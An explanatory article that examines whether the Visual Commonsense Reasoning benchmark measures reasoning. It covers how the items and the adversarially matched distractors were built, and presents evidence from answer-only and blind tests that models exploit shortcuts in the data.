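# Do multiple-choice visual commonsense benchmarks measure reasoning?

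## What does the Visual Commonsense Reasoning benchmark ask, and how is it scored?

Visual Commonsense Reasoning (VCR) is a benchmark for AI models that take in both pictures and text. Each item pairs a still from a film with a question about the people in it. The model picks one of four answers, then one of four rationales, which are short explanations of why the correct answer is correct. Zellers, Bisk and colleagues, at the University of Washington and the Allen Institute for AI, introduced VCR in *From Recognition to Cognition* (2018). Computer vision systems of the time could already detect objects reliably, and the team wanted to test whether models could also infer what people in a scene are doing, what they want and what will probably happen next. Researchers have since questioned whether a high score shows that a model made any such inference.

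### One item, from picture to rationale

In the paper's first example, three people are eating together in a diner. A server, [person3], has brought food to the table, and one diner is pointing at another. The question is "Why is [person4] pointing at [person1]?" The four possible answers are that he is telling [person3] that [person1] ordered the pancakes, that he just told a joke, that he feels accusatory towards [person1], and that he is giving [person1] directions. The pancakes answer is correct. The model is also given four rationales. The correct one is that [person3] is bringing food to the table and may not know who ordered what. The other three are that [person1] already has the pancakes in front of him, that [person4] is taking everyone's order and wanted clarification, and that [person3] is looking at the pancakes while she and [person2] smile slightly.

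An object detector can find the people, plates and cups here, but that isn't enough to answer the question. A later research poster, *Natural Language Rationales with Full-Stack Visual Reasoning*, reuses the item and splits the work into three layers. The first is the raw features, which are a waitress, some food and two other people. The second is the relations between them, delivering and pointing. The third is the inference that the waitress doesn't know whose order is whose, which no region of the picture shows. The first wrong rationale is false because the server hasn't put the pancakes down yet. Another is false because [person4] is a customer, so he isn't taking orders. A third cites smiles that may well be real but don't explain the pointing.

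Person tags such as [person4] link words in the text to regions of the image, each with a bounding box, an outline and a class label such as "person". Mask R-CNN, an off-the-shelf object detector, marks the regions before anyone writes a question. It also tags objects, so an item can mention [dog1] or [pottedplant6]. Zellers and colleagues excluded phrases like "the man on the left in the white shirt" and used tags instead, so a model doesn't have to work out which person a description refers to before it can start on the question.

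### How the questions and correct answers came about

The stills come from film clips in the Large Scale Movie Description Challenge and on a YouTube channel of film excerpts. Software cut the clips into shots and kept the middle frame of each. A classifier, whose first version was trained on 2,000 images that Zellers labelled by hand, then discarded dull frames. Workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, wrote one to three questions per image, each with a correct answer and a rationale.

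Unlike the models, these workers saw text describing the clip around the still. In one example, the caption mentions someone lifting an adrenaline needle. The worker asked what [person1] is doing, answered that [person1] is injecting a needle into someone on the floor, and cited the needle in [person1]'s hand and the stabbing motion as evidence. That rationale uses only what the still could show, though the caption probably made it easier to write. The team supplied the text to help workers ask about what happens next, so some correct answers may depend on information outside the picture. Other workers answered the finished items with high accuracy, which suggests that this is uncommon.

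The appendix of *From Recognition to Cognition* describes how the team controlled quality. Workers had to pass an exam before starting. The team paid 22 cents for each set of question, answer and rationale, which workers said came to $8 to $25 an hour. The interface set minimum lengths and required tags. Early on, some workers wrote detailed stories with only a loose connection to the image, so the team made them rate each answer as likely, possible or unlikely, and the stories became rarer. The instructions also discouraged questions like "What is person1 wearing?"

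Nobody wrote a wrong answer. An algorithm, adversarial matching, produced all the wrong options by reusing correct responses to other questions.

The benchmark contains about 290,000 questions on 110,000 stills from more than 2,000 films. The released data contain 212,923 questions for training, 26,534 for validation and 25,263 for testing, and another portion was held back for later blind evaluation. The data are split by film, so no test film appears in the training set. Questions average under 7 words, answers about 7.5 and rationales about 16.

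Zellers and colleagues also sorted the questions into types by searching for trigger words:

| Type | Share | Some trigger words | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explanation | 38% | why, how come | Why is [person11] wearing sunglasses inside? |
| Activity | 24% | doing, looking, playing | What are [person1] and [person2] doing? |
| Temporal | 13% | before, after, next | What will [person6] do after unpacking the groceries? |
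| Mental | 8% | feeling, thinking, upset | What is [person3] thinking while [person5] shakes his hand? |
| Role | 7% | relation, occupation | What is [person1]'s relation to [person4]? |
| Scene | 5% | where, near | Where is [person1] now? |
| Hypothetical | 5% | if, would, could | What would happen if [person3] fell asleep? |

These shares describe how the questions are worded. As the authors concede, they are at best a rough guide to the inference each question needs. For example, answering "Why does person1 feel embarrassed?" takes both an explanation and a guess at someone's mental state. A "why" question can also be easy.

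### Three scores

VCR has two subtasks and a combined score. In Q→A, the model sees the image and the question and chooses among four answers. In QA→R, it sees the image, the question and the correct answer, and chooses among four rationales. Q→AR counts an item as right only if both choices are right. Write $a_i = 1$ if the model answers item $i$ correctly and $r_i = 1$ if it picks the correct rationale, with 0 otherwise. Over $N$ items the scores are then

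$$\text{Q→A} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_i a_i, \qquad \text{QA→R} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_i r_i, \qquad \text{Q→AR} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_i a_i r_i.$$

A model that guesses at random gets 25% on each subtask and 6.25% (1/4 × 1/4) on Q→AR, which requires both answers to be correct. For better models, the Q→AR score also depends on how often errors on the two subtasks fall on the same items. A model with 80% on each subtask gets 64% on Q→AR if its errors are independent, 80% if they coincide completely and 60% if they never overlap.

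QA→R supplies the correct answer regardless of which answer the model chose earlier. Suppose a model chose the answer that [person4] just told a joke. In QA→R it is still given the pancakes answer and must choose a rationale for it. If it picks the one about the server, it scores on QA→R but not on Q→AR. The benchmark's leaderboard page, *Visual Commonsense Reasoning*, lists an extreme case from 2019, an entry that scored 17.7% on answers (below chance), 74.1% on rationales, and 13.3% combined. The two choices need not come from the same trained model, since Zellers and colleagues trained each of their models separately for the two subtasks.

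The leaderboard requires a system to predict the answer before the rationale. The rationale options fit the correct answer closely, so a model that read them first could use them to infer the answer. To deter this, the leaderboard has teams submit rationale predictions for each of the four possible answers.

Zellers and colleagues chose multiple choice over having the model write its own answer and explanation because the automatic metrics for generated text were poor. These metrics often rated wrong machine-written text above correct human-written text, and the quality of a free-form explanation is even harder to grade. Multiple choice can be scored by counting correct answers, but it requires three wrong options for every right one, and the wrong options can give the answer away.

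### The worry that shaped the design

That had already happened in visual question answering, the older task of answering questions about pictures. In *Making the V in VQA Matter*, Goyal, Khot and colleagues (2016) found that "tennis" was the correct answer to 41% of the questions in the VQA dataset that began "What sport is". Answering "yes" to every question that began "Do you see a" gave 87% accuracy, because people who wrote questions while looking at a picture tended to ask about things in it. A model given only the question scored 48.2%, compared with 60.4% for the best model that also used the image. Multiple choice added another problem. In *Being Negative but Constructively*, Chao, Hu and Sha (2017) trained a model on only the answer options of another dataset, Visual7W, and it scored 52.9%, where chance was 25%. The wrong options had been written by people and were seldom correct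 answers elsewhere in the data, so a rule that counted how often each phrase had been correct in training reached 48.7%.

Text-only benchmarks had similar problems. In natural language inference, a model labels whether a hypothesis follows from a premise, contradicts it or does neither. In *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018) gave a simple text classifier only the hypothesis, and it still labelled about 67% of one dataset (SNLI) and 53% of another (MultiNLI) correctly. Always guessing the most common label gives about 35%. The hurried workers who wrote the hypotheses had habits, such as adding "not" or "nobody" to produce a contradiction. In *The Effect of Different Writing Tasks on Linguistic Style*, Schwartz, Sap and colleagues (2017) found that a linear classifier could tell right from wrong story endings by their style,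 without access to the story. Yejin Choi co-authored both that paper and the VCR paper.

### Shortcuts, artefacts and validity

Gururangan and colleagues called such patterns annotation artefacts. These are traces of how people wrote a dataset, and they predict which option is correct. *HypoNLI* (2020) lists "statistical irregularities" and "partial-input heuristics" as other names for the same phenomenon.

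The term "shortcut" is broader and covers any cue that yields the right option without the process that the test targets. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) defines shortcuts as decision rules that do well on standard benchmarks and fail under harder conditions. Its example is a classifier that recognises cows by the grass around them and fails when a cow stands on a beach. That cue exists because cows mostly stand on grass, not because an annotator introduced it. The paper also points to education research, where rote learning helps students on typical multiple-choice exams.

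The usual way to look for either is a partial-input test, which scores a model with the image, the question or both withheld. A blind test withholds only the image, while an answer-only test shows only the options. These tests are still in use and still reveal problems. *Jako Tako or Fluent?* (2026), a Polish benchmark of images and text, includes one run without the image and another without the question. *MMGist* (2026) reports text-only accuracy of 66.7% on AI2D, a test about diagrams, and 51.2% on the expert-knowledge benchmark MMMU. It attributes such results partly to wording that leaks the answer and partly to facts that models already know. A high blind score shows that the items didn't need the picture, but a model that knows the relevant facts could in principle have reasoned its way to the answers from the text.

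This bears on construct validity, which is how well a score reflects the ability the test claims to measure. Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring what Matters*, reviewed 445 benchmarks for language models and found that only 53.4% of the articles offered any evidence of construct validity. A benchmark's name is poor evidence of what it measures. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (2026) compared how 56 benchmarks rank models and found that the accuracy score of one bias test, BBQ, ranked them more like the reasoning tests than like other bias tests.

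### What "reasoning" would have to mean

When benchmarks in the review defined what they measure, Bean and colleagues judged nearly half of the definitions contested. For VCR, the most useful definition to start from is probably the one in *A Case Study of the Shortcut Effects in Visual Commonsense Reasoning* (Ye and Kovashka, 2021). They define reasoning as a generalisable process that analyses the structure of the world, attends to the links between participants in a scene, and works out how these correspond to what the question is about. They add that, ideally, the process persists when the answer options are reworded slightly without changing their meaning.

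This definition leads to predictions we can test. A model that reasons through the diner item should still get it right when "He" in an option becomes "[person4]", because both refer to the same man. It should generally do worse without the picture, which shows how the participants are connected. If the process is generalisable, it should also work on items built in a different way. Failing these tests counts against reasoning more than passing them counts for it, partly because a model can rely heavily on knowledge. As Bean and colleagues note, commonsense reasoning is hard to separate from what a model already knows. In the diner item, the model may know that servers often forget who ordered what, but it has to infer that this applies to the table in the picture. Its choice among four options doesn't show how much it relied on knowledge and how much on inference.

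Nwadike, Iklassov and colleagues (2026) define reasoning more strictly in *Measuring AI Reasoning*, as a search through intermediate steps in which both the next step and the stopping point depend on what the search has found so far. They distinguish it from "comprehension", meaning learned associations that also survive paraphrase. In one of their examples, from the text benchmark CommonsenseQA, Sammy wants to go where the people are, and the correct option is "populated areas". The association between "people" and "populated" is enough to choose it. So the stability under rewording that Ye and Kovashka ask for isn't enough to distinguish comprehension from reasoning.

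No VCR score could show whether a model meets that stricter standard, because a model submits only its choices, not the steps it took to reach them. Researchers can use existing data to test a more modest claim, that VCR scores reflect a process that uses the picture and the question together and doesn't depend on the exact wording of the options. Evidence against the modest claim would also count against the stricter one.

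## How does adversarial matching produce the wrong answers?

A model gets a VCR item right by choosing the correct option over three wrong ones, so what the test measures depends heavily on where the wrong options come from. Adversarial matching reuses each correct answer, with its tags changed, as a wrong answer to three other questions, and each correct rationale as a wrong rationale for three other items. In the diner item, the option that [person4] is giving [person1] directions must originally have been a worker's correct answer about a different scene.

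*From Recognition to Cognition* requires a distractor to be relevant enough to the question that a model might choose it, but not so close in meaning to the correct response that it is also correct. These requirements conflict because the responses that best fit a question tend to be correct.

### Scoring a candidate

The algorithm gives a weight to every pairing of a question with another question's correct response:

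$$W_{i,j} = \log P_{rel}(q_i, r_j) + \lambda \log\left(1 - P_{sim}(r_i, r_j)\right)$$

Here $q_i$ is the question, $r_i$ its correct response and $r_j$ the candidate distractor. For rationales, $q_i$ is the question together with its correct answer. $P_{rel}$ is one model's estimate of the probability that $r_j$ is a valid response to $q_i$. $P_{sim}$ is another model's estimate of the probability that $r_i$ and $r_j$ mean the same thing. Both logarithms are zero or negative, so the highest possible weight is 0. The constant λ sets how much similarity to the correct response lowers a candidate's weight.

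Take three invented candidates for one question. Two are close to the correct answer in meaning and fit the question very well. The other is clearly different and fits less well. With natural logarithms, the weights come out as follows:

| Candidate | $P_{rel}$ | $P_{sim}$ | W at λ = 0.01 | W at λ = 0.1 | W at λ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Near-paraphrase | 0.9 | 0.95 | −0.14 | −0.40 | −3.10 |
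| Closer paraphrase | 0.9 | 0.99 | −0.15 | −0.57 | −4.71 |
| Distinct answer | 0.6 | 0.1 | −0.51 | −0.52 | −0.62 |

VCR uses λ = 0.1 for answers. At that value, the near-paraphrase scores log 0.9 + 0.1 × log 0.05, or about −0.40, and beats the distinct answer, which scores −0.52. But an answer that is 95% likely to mean the same as the correct one makes a poor wrong answer. The near-paraphrase would lose only if its $P_{sim}$ were above roughly 0.984.

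For rationales, λ is 0.01, and the distinct candidate ranks below both paraphrases. In this example, the penalty would matter only if the similarity model's probability equaled 1 to about eighteen decimal places.

The penalty has more influence when many candidates are about equally relevant, which is probably common in a large pool. For example, if one candidate has $P_{rel}$ = 0.98 and $P_{sim}$ = 0.5, and another has $P_{rel}$ = 0.95 and $P_{sim}$ = 0.05, the less similar one scores higher at λ = 0.1 (−0.06 versus −0.09), but the more similar one scores higher at λ = 0.01 (−0.03 versus −0.05).

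### Three rounds of matching

Maximum-weight bipartite matching pairs each question with exactly one response and each response with exactly one question, choosing the pairing with the highest total weight. If each question instead took its highest-weighted candidates, vague responses such as "She is upset" would appear as distractors throughout the dataset, and a model could learn to avoid them.

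A question therefore doesn't always get its best candidate. Suppose question 1 has weights of −0.40 for candidate X and −0.52 for candidate Y, while question 2 has −0.10 for X and −2.00 for Y. Giving question 1 its better candidate, X, leaves question 2 with Y, for a total of −2.40. The opposite arrangement has a higher total, −0.62, so question 1 gets Y. The matching also has to use every response, including those that suit no other question in the pool, so some items probably end up with distractors that nobody would pick.

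Each round of matching supplies one distractor per question, so the team ran three rounds. From the second round on, $P_{sim}$ is the highest similarity between the candidate and any response already in the item. This lowers a candidate's weight if it resembles either the correct response or an earlier distractor.

The VCR (2018) readme describes a field in the released data that gives the round in which each option was added to an item. The values [2, 0, 3, 1] mean that the second option is the original correct answer and the fourth was the first distractor chosen. Another field identifies the question from which each wrong option came. Either field would reveal the correct option, so the test file omits such information.

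### The two models behind the weight

The team measured relevance with the smaller "Base" version of BERT, a pretrained language model. The input was a question and one response joined into a single text, with "car" replacing [car3] and a gender-neutral name such as Casey replacing a person tag. During training, a quarter of the responses were the question's own and the rest were random ones from elsewhere, and the model learned to tell them apart. The team trained a separate copy for each portion of the data, using only the other portions, so that no copy scored pairs it had been trained on.

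For similarity, they used ESIM+ELMo, a text model that is less accurate than BERT but much cheaper to run on millions of pairs. It does natural language inference, and $P_{sim}$ is the higher of its two probabilities that one response follows from the other (entailment), one for each direction:

$$P_{sim}(r_i, r_j) = \max\{P(\text{entailment} \mid r_i, r_j),\ P(\text{entailment} \mid r_j, r_i)\}$$

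A distractor is unusable if the correct answer entails it, even if it doesn't entail the correct answer. If the correct answer is that someone is angry and about to leave, then "is angry" is also true. The team trained the model that detects entailment on SNLI and MultiNLI, the two inference datasets in which Gururangan and colleagues had found annotation artefacts. The model still had trouble recognising paraphrases, so the team translated SNLI sentences into German and back and added the results as further examples of entailment.

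Wang, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Dataset Bias Mitigation in Multiple-Choice Visual Question Answering and Beyond*, argue that similarity scores of this sort confuse wording with meaning. In one of their examples, a sentence describes a barber and a man waiting in the barber's chair. Changing "man" to "woman" makes the sentence false but still gets a similarity score of 0.921, while a reworded sentence that is still true gets 0.635. A method that relied on such scores would reject good distractors and accept some that are true. The objection about rejecting good distractors is weaker against VCR than it looks, because a model trained on SNLI should normally treat the change from "man" to "woman" as a contradiction and give it a low $P_{sim}$. The objection about accepting true distractors applies more directly, given the trouble with paraphrases.

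### Tags, buckets and folds

Most responses contain tags such as [person5] or [dog1], which may not exist in another item's image, so a set of rules rewrites a candidate response's tags to match the objects in the new image before the pair is scored. With some probability, a tag becomes one already used in the new question or its correct response. Otherwise, it becomes a random tag from the image.

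The remapping rules sometimes produce nonsense. Zellers and colleagues give the example "person1 is kissing person1", but they didn't think this mattered much because the method remaps every response anew for each question. Some versions should therefore make sense, and the relevance model should score those higher.

This step is one reason the method is hard to reuse. In *Code for adversarial matching procedure*, Suglia (2021) asked the benchmark's discussion group for a script that would work on other datasets. Zellers offered a starting point but doubted that the method was ready for general use, because many low-level details, such as the renaming of objects in each image, would need adjusting for each dataset.

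The team also restricted which responses could be used as wrong answers. They split the data by film into 11 folds of about 26,000 items and matched each fold separately, which keeps training answers from reappearing as options in the test set. Within each fold, they formed buckets of about 3,000 items. They put responses with female pronouns in one group, those with male pronouns in another and the rest in a neutral group. For answers, they also separated question types, so the wrong answers to a "who" question come mostly from other "who" questions. For rationales, they grouped items whose questions and answers used similar words.

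Buckets reduce computation, which was the original bottleneck. Scoring every pair in a fold of 26,000 takes about 680 million comparisons, and buckets of 3,000 reduce that to about 80 million. Grouping by pronoun also removes a shortcut. If the question is about a woman and only one option says "she", a model can pick that option without any commonsense. This doesn't work when all four options say "she".

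### Choosing λ

A higher λ makes the test easier for both people and models because it pushes the distractors further from the correct response. Zellers and colleagues had workers answer 100 validation items at each of several values of λ, then chose 0.1 for answers and 0.01 for rationales, where people scored roughly 90% and the relevance model still did poorly. Human accuracy on VCR therefore depends partly on the choice of λ. That choice was based on imprecise estimates, since a score near 90% on 100 items has a standard error of about 3 points.

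The paper doesn't explain why the penalty could be ten times weaker for rationales, but their length is a plausible reason. Two 16-word rationales rarely entail each other, so a rationale chosen as a wrong answer is less likely to be correct by accident.

### What reuse removes

After three rounds, every response appears in four items, once as the correct option and three times as a wrong one. Knowing which response it is therefore says nothing about whether it is correct:

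$$P(\text{correct} \mid \text{response}) = \frac{1}{1+3} = 25\%$$

The same holds for any feature of the response itself, such as its length, its vocabulary or its use of the word "because". A quarter of the options with any such feature are correct, the same share as among options without it. The phrase count that worked for Chao and colleagues on Visual7W would be uninformative on VCR because it would be the same for every response.

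Using each response once as a correct answer and three times as a distractor doesn't guarantee that answer-only biases disappear, although Zellers and colleagues conclude that it resolves the problem. A feature can be balanced over the whole dataset but unbalanced within each item. Suppose that in half the items, the correct answer mentions a gun and no distractor does. In the other half, all three distractors mention a gun and the correct answer doesn't. Every response still appears once as correct and three times as wrong, but a rule that always picks an option with a gun scores 50%, and a rule that picks the odd one out scores 100%.

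Real items are much less tidy than this. The relevance term tends to reduce such patterns because it favours distractors on the question's topic, but the similarity term tends to increase them because it favours distractors that are unlike the correct response. Experiments are needed to show whether a model can exploit this.

### The answer-only test

To find out, Zellers and colleagues trained BERT-Base on the answer options alone, for VCR and four multiple-choice video datasets. MovieQA is about films, TVQA about television programmes, PororoQA about a cartoon and TGIF-QA about animated GIFs. The video datasets have five options per question, so chance is 20%, compared with 25% for VCR. The last column of the table puts the datasets on a common scale by dividing the points above chance by the points between chance and a perfect score.

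| Dataset | Who or what supplied the wrong options | Training items | Chance | Answer-only accuracy | Share of the possible gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MovieQA | People | 9,848 | 20% | 33.8% | 17% |
| PororoQA | People | 7,530 | 20% | 43.1% | 29% |
| TVQA | People | 122,039 | 20% | 45.0% | 31% |
| TGIF-QA | An algorithm | 73,179 | 20% | 45.8% | 32% |
| VCR, Q→A | Adversarial matching | 212,923 | 25% | 27.6% | 3% |
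| VCR, QA→R | Adversarial matching | 212,923 | 25% | 26.3% | 2% |
| VCR, Q→A, small sample | Adversarial matching | 9,848 | 25% | 25.5% | under 1% |
| VCR, QA→R, small sample | Adversarial matching | 9,848 | 25% | 25.3% | under 1% |

The small samples make the comparison with MovieQA fairer because BERT trains on the same number of items from each dataset. BERT learned a substantial cue from MovieQA's options and almost none from VCR's.

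*From Recognition to Cognition* attributes the higher scores to people writing the wrong answers, as they did for most of the comparison datasets. In *MovieQA* (2015), annotators read a paragraph of plot and a question, then wrote the correct answer and four wrong ones. The instructions for PororoQA, printed in *DeepStory* (2017), asked for "four wrong answers for deception". People who write wrong answers leave clues to which answer is correct. In *TVQA* (2018), the correct answers are longer on average than the wrong ones, and the simplest baseline picks the longest option.

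Some of these traces are specific to one dataset. In *What Gives the Answer Away?* (2020), text models given the questions and options but no video scored 37.3% on MovieQA and 48.9% on TVQA, and models given only the options scored nearly as high. Models trained on one dataset and tested on the other scored only 31.2% and 33.5%. Those scores are still well above the 20% expected by chance, so the two groups of writers seem to have shared some habits.

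TGIF-QA doesn't fit the explanation. Workers described what happened in each GIF, templates turned the descriptions into questions, and an algorithm chose the wrong options from phrases already in the dataset. As Jang, Song and colleagues (2017), in *TGIF-QA*, describe it, the algorithm first picks four verbs that are unlike the verb in the correct answer and unlike each other, then looks for phrases to go with them. Nobody sat down to write a wrong answer, and yet TGIF-QA has the highest answer-only score in the table. (Zellers and colleagues had to make their own split of this dataset, because models that did well on held-out training data failed on the official test set.)

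So using real answers as wrong options isn't enough to remove the bias. A likely reason *TGIF-QA* is still biased is that its procedure, unlike VCR's, doesn't fix how often each response is reused. A common action such as smiling could therefore be correct far more often than it is wrong, and the reverse could be true of a rarer phrase. The algorithm also favors unusual combinations of verbs, which may add to the bias. If this explanation is right, TGIF-QA is better evidence for the matching step than the three datasets with human-written distractors, though the paper's own account is wrong about this case.

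### The small excess over chance

VCR's 27.6% and 26.3% are low, but they are too far above chance to be noise, so something in the options must distinguish the correct one. With 26,534 validation items, a guessing model would usually score within about half a point of 25%. The test set gives nearly the same figures, 27.7% and 26.2%. An LSTM with ELMo word representations, which also saw only the responses, did slightly better on validation, with 28.1% for answers and 28.7% for rationales.

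Faulty tag remapping is a plausible cause of the above-chance accuracy, though this is an inference that Zellers and colleagues did not test. A correct response keeps the tags its writer chose, while a program assigns the tags in a distractor, so only a distractor can describe someone kissing themselves because of a remapping error. Writers may also favour certain people in a picture, such as [person1], while the program often picks at random. Reusing responses can't balance these differences, because the tags are the one part of a response that changes between items. The results on the small samples are consistent with a faint cue of this kind, which a model would need many examples to learn. Masking every tag in every option would be a simple check, since accuracy should fall to about 25% if remapping is the cause.

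### A much higher answer-only score

Wang and colleagues ran what appears to be the same test and got a very different result. They trained RoBERTa, a later and better-trained relative of BERT, on VCR's options alone. It chose the correct answer 51.84% of the time and the correct rationale 58.39% of the time. On the scale of the table above, those scores are 36% and 45% of the possible gain. Both are higher, and therefore worse, than the figures for the datasets that VCR had compared well with.

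Their explanation is that the distractors resemble each other more than they resemble the correct answer. They measured this with sentence embeddings, which represent texts as points that lie closer together when their meanings are similar. The average similarity was 0.31 between a correct answer and its distractors, and 0.36 among the distractors. Even the thousandth-closest match to each correct answer, among correct answers to other questions, was more similar to it (0.34) than its own distractors were. This is a much weaker form of the odd-one-out pattern in the gun example.

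Whether a model reads the options separately or together could account for part of the disagreement. The BERT in *From Recognition to Cognition* scored each option in a separate sequence, so it had no direct way to detect that three options belonged together. If RoBERTa read all four at once, it could have compared them. Reusing answers balances the options individually but doesn't protect against that comparison.

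But Wang and colleagues' own evidence shows that the similarity gap can't be the only cue. They built new distractors by adding image information to the matching and then having ChatGPT refine the results. The gap reverses in the rebuilt test set, where similarity is 0.35 between correct answers and distractors and 0.33 among distractors. An answer-only model retrained with the new options still scored 46.52% on answers and 52.53% on rationales. Either a larger cue survived the rebuilding or the new options introduced their own cues.

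A high answer-only score is stronger evidence than a low one, because it shows that a cue exists, unless the experiment leaked the labels. A low score shows only that one model failed to find a cue. The 24-point gap on answers is large enough that it is worth checking for a leak or a difference in how the two teams prepared the tags, ideally by running both models in the same code. Until then, the safe reading is that reuse removed the prior on individual responses but probably left the options informative as a set.

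### Choosing distractors without the picture

The relevance model doesn't take the image as input. Remapping uses the list of detected objects, so a distractor won't refer to a [dog1] that isn't there, but nothing checks untagged words against the image. A distractor can mention a computer or a ritual that doesn't appear in the image and still read as a sensible reply to a short question like "Why is [person2] looking down?"

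For 100 VCR items, Wang and colleagues asked three annotators to count the words and short phrases in each option that were unrelated to the picture or the question. Wrong options averaged 1.14 and correct ones 0.18. A model can use this difference by checking which option mentions things in the picture, without considering the question. *Do Vision-Language Transformers Exhibit Visual Commonsense?* (Li, Guo and colleagues, 2023) found that models shown the image but not the question still chose the correct answer 56% to 61% of the time.

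Because adversarial matching doesn't take the image into account, a distractor can also happen to be true of the new image. Nobody reviewed the finished items individually to catch such cases, but high human accuracy suggests that they are rare.

### Options that are too different

Zellers and colleagues themselves suspected that the similarity penalty makes the options so varied that some rationales are better justifications than others, whatever the picture shows. One of their examples asks what [person1] would do if she caught two others whispering, and the correct answer is that she would switch their seats. The correct rationale is about teachers separating students who talk in class. The other three are about cramped plane seats, people who want to sit near a stage, and a plane that is nearly full. All three mention seats, as the correct answer does, which is presumably why the relevance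 model scored them highly. Only the rationale about teachers relates to whispering, so a reader can pick it without seeing the still.

This cue lies in the fit between the rationale and the text before it, so it needn't show up in an answer-only test. That is consistent with BERT's 26.3% on rationales, the lower of its two answer-only scores. The penalty is a less convincing explanation, since rationales have the smaller λ, at which even close paraphrases lose very little weight. The pool alone may explain the variety, because almost every rationale in VCR is unique and a bucket of 3,000 may not contain three others about whispering in class.

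A later benchmark suggests that the problem can become severe. *Premise-based Multimodal Reasoning* (2021) pairs images with a written premise and at first made distractors the way VCR does. VL-BERT, a model that takes both images and text, scored 100% on the resulting test set. The paper attributes this to too much emphasis on difference from the correct response, and its revised method keeps only the step that swaps the objects in a candidate. People scored 86% on 50 items made with the simpler method. VL-BERT makes many mistakes on VCR itself, so matching doesn't always produce such easy items. Their difficulty depends on the pool of responses and on λ, so a team applying the method to new data has to check both again.

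## How well do models score when part of the input is hidden?

*From Recognition to Cognition* reports that BERT scored barely above chance on VCR when given only the answer options. When given the question as well, but not the picture, it chose the correct answer more than half the time and outscored most of the paper's models that used the pictures.

### The first scores on VCR

These are the test-set results from 2018, in per cent. Later models have long since passed all of them.

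| Model | Sees the picture | Q→A | QA→R | Q→AR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance | – | 25.0 | 25.0 | 6.2 |
| BERT, options only | No | 27.7 | 26.2 | 7.3 |
| ESIM+ELMo | No | 45.9 | 55.1 | 25.6 |
| BERT | No | 53.9 | 64.5 | 35.0 |
| Bottom-Up Top-Down | Yes | 44.1 | 25.1 | 11.0 |
| RevisitedVQA | Yes | 40.5 | 33.7 | 13.8 |
| MUTAN | Yes | 45.5 | 32.2 | 14.6 |
| MLB | Yes | 46.2 | 36.8 | 17.2 |
| R2C | Yes | 65.1 | 67.3 | 44.0 |

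The four models from Bottom-Up Top-Down to MLB came from earlier work on visual question answering. The best of them, MLB, got both choices right on 17.2% of items, about half as many as BERT got right without pictures.

The pictures may still have been useful, because the four older models also differed from BERT in how they handled text. They represented words with GloVe, which gives each word one fixed vector, while BERT's representation of a word depends on the sentence around it. Three of the four also normally choose among about a thousand common short answers, whereas VCR's options are whole sentences.

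R2C (Recognition to Cognition Networks), the VCR team's own model, combines BERT's text representations with the image. It pairs each tag with visual features from the tagged region, and each ordinary word with features from the whole image. For every word in an option, it then finds the most relevant question words and objects. A final network, which the team called the reasoning module, processes the result, and the model scores the option.

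Zellers and colleagues then removed or replaced parts of R2C. With GloVe in place of BERT, its validation scores fell from 63.8% to 46.4% on answers, from 67.2% to 38.3% on rationales, and from 43.1% to 18.3% combined. MLB, an older model, scored 45.5%, 36.1% and 17.0% on the same data, so R2C's lead over the older models came mostly from better text representations. Removing the reasoning module lowered the combined score by only 0.9 points.

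R2C and BERT use the same text representations, so comparing them is the fairer way to measure what the image adds. On the test set, R2C scored 11.2 points higher than BERT on answers but only 2.8 points higher on rationales.

### The picture and the question overlap

The validation scores make it possible to compare four conditions. For rationales, "question" here means the question together with its correct answer.

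| Seen besides the options | Model | Q→A | QA→R |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | BERT | 27.6 | 26.3 |
| Picture | R2C without the question | 48.3 | 43.5 |
| Question | BERT | 53.8 | 64.1 |
| Question | R2C without visual features | 53.1 | 63.2 |
| Picture and question | R2C | 63.8 | 67.2 |

Showing the picture raises answer scores by about 21 points when the question is hidden, but by only 10 when it is shown. The difference is larger for rationales, at 17 points without the question and 3 with it. These figures are rough because the rows mix two models, but they suggest that the picture and the text often contain the same clues to the correct choice.

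A question can contain the visual details needed to answer it, as in an example Zellers and colleagues use to explain BERT's input format. The question asks why someone is riding a motorcycle in a hospital gown, and the answer is that she had to leave the hospital in a hurry. The writer needed the picture to notice the gown and the motorcycle, but the question mentions both, so answering it requires only an inference from text, which may well be a commonsense inference but isn't a visual one.

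A good part of BERT's blind accuracy on VCR came from VCR's own training data. When BERT was trained on 9,848 questions instead of 212,923, its accuracy fell to 39.9% on answers and 50.9% on rationales. After training on 9,848 MovieQA questions, BERT scored 35.4% blind on that benchmark, which has five options per question. As a share of the possible gain over chance, the two answer scores are nearly equal, at 20% for VCR and 19% for MovieQA.

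BERT had the same pretraining in both runs, so the other 14 points came from training on more VCR items. Those items could have taught it general facts about how people behave or, equally, what VCR's writers tend to say about film stills. Accuracy alone can't distinguish between the two.

### Later models without the picture or the question

In 2023, Li and colleagues ran similar tests on three stronger models, UNITER, VL-BERT and VILLA. All three process text and image regions together and were trained on large collections of captioned images before VCR.

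| Model | Score | Full input | No picture | No question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UNITER | Q→A | 74.4 | 59.6 | 59.3 |
| UNITER | QA→R | 76.9 | 68.6 | 57.2 |
| UNITER | Q→AR | 57.5 | 41.0 | 34.5 |
| VL-BERT | Q→A | 72.6 | 58.8 | 56.4 |
| VL-BERT | QA→R | 74.0 | 66.0 | 53.5 |
| VL-BERT | Q→AR | 54.0 | 38.9 | 30.8 |
| VILLA | Q→A | 75.4 | 60.5 | 60.6 |
| VILLA | QA→R | 78.7 | 71.0 | 58.8 |
| VILLA | Q→AR | 59.5 | 43.1 | 36.2 |

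Without the picture, the models lost 14 or 15 points on answers and about 8 on rationales. They kept 70% to 71% of their above-chance accuracy on answers and 84% to 86% on rationales. R2C had kept 72% and 91% without visual features. The three newer models date from around 2020, about two years after R2C, but the relative reliance on text and pictures had changed very little. Without the picture, VILLA scored 43.1% on the combined measure, matching R2C's validation score with the picture, so a model could rise far on the VCR leaderboard by improving only how it handles language.

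Li and colleagues blame links between the query text and the option text, which are strongest when the options are rationales. They also found that the models' attention weights from text went mostly to other text. This fits their explanation, though attention weights only roughly indicate what a model depends on.

UNITER still chose the correct answer 59.3% of the time when the question was hidden, and matching options to the question can't explain that score. The most likely reason is that adversarial matching takes the wrong options from other pictures, so a model can often find the correct option by picking the one that best fits the picture shown.

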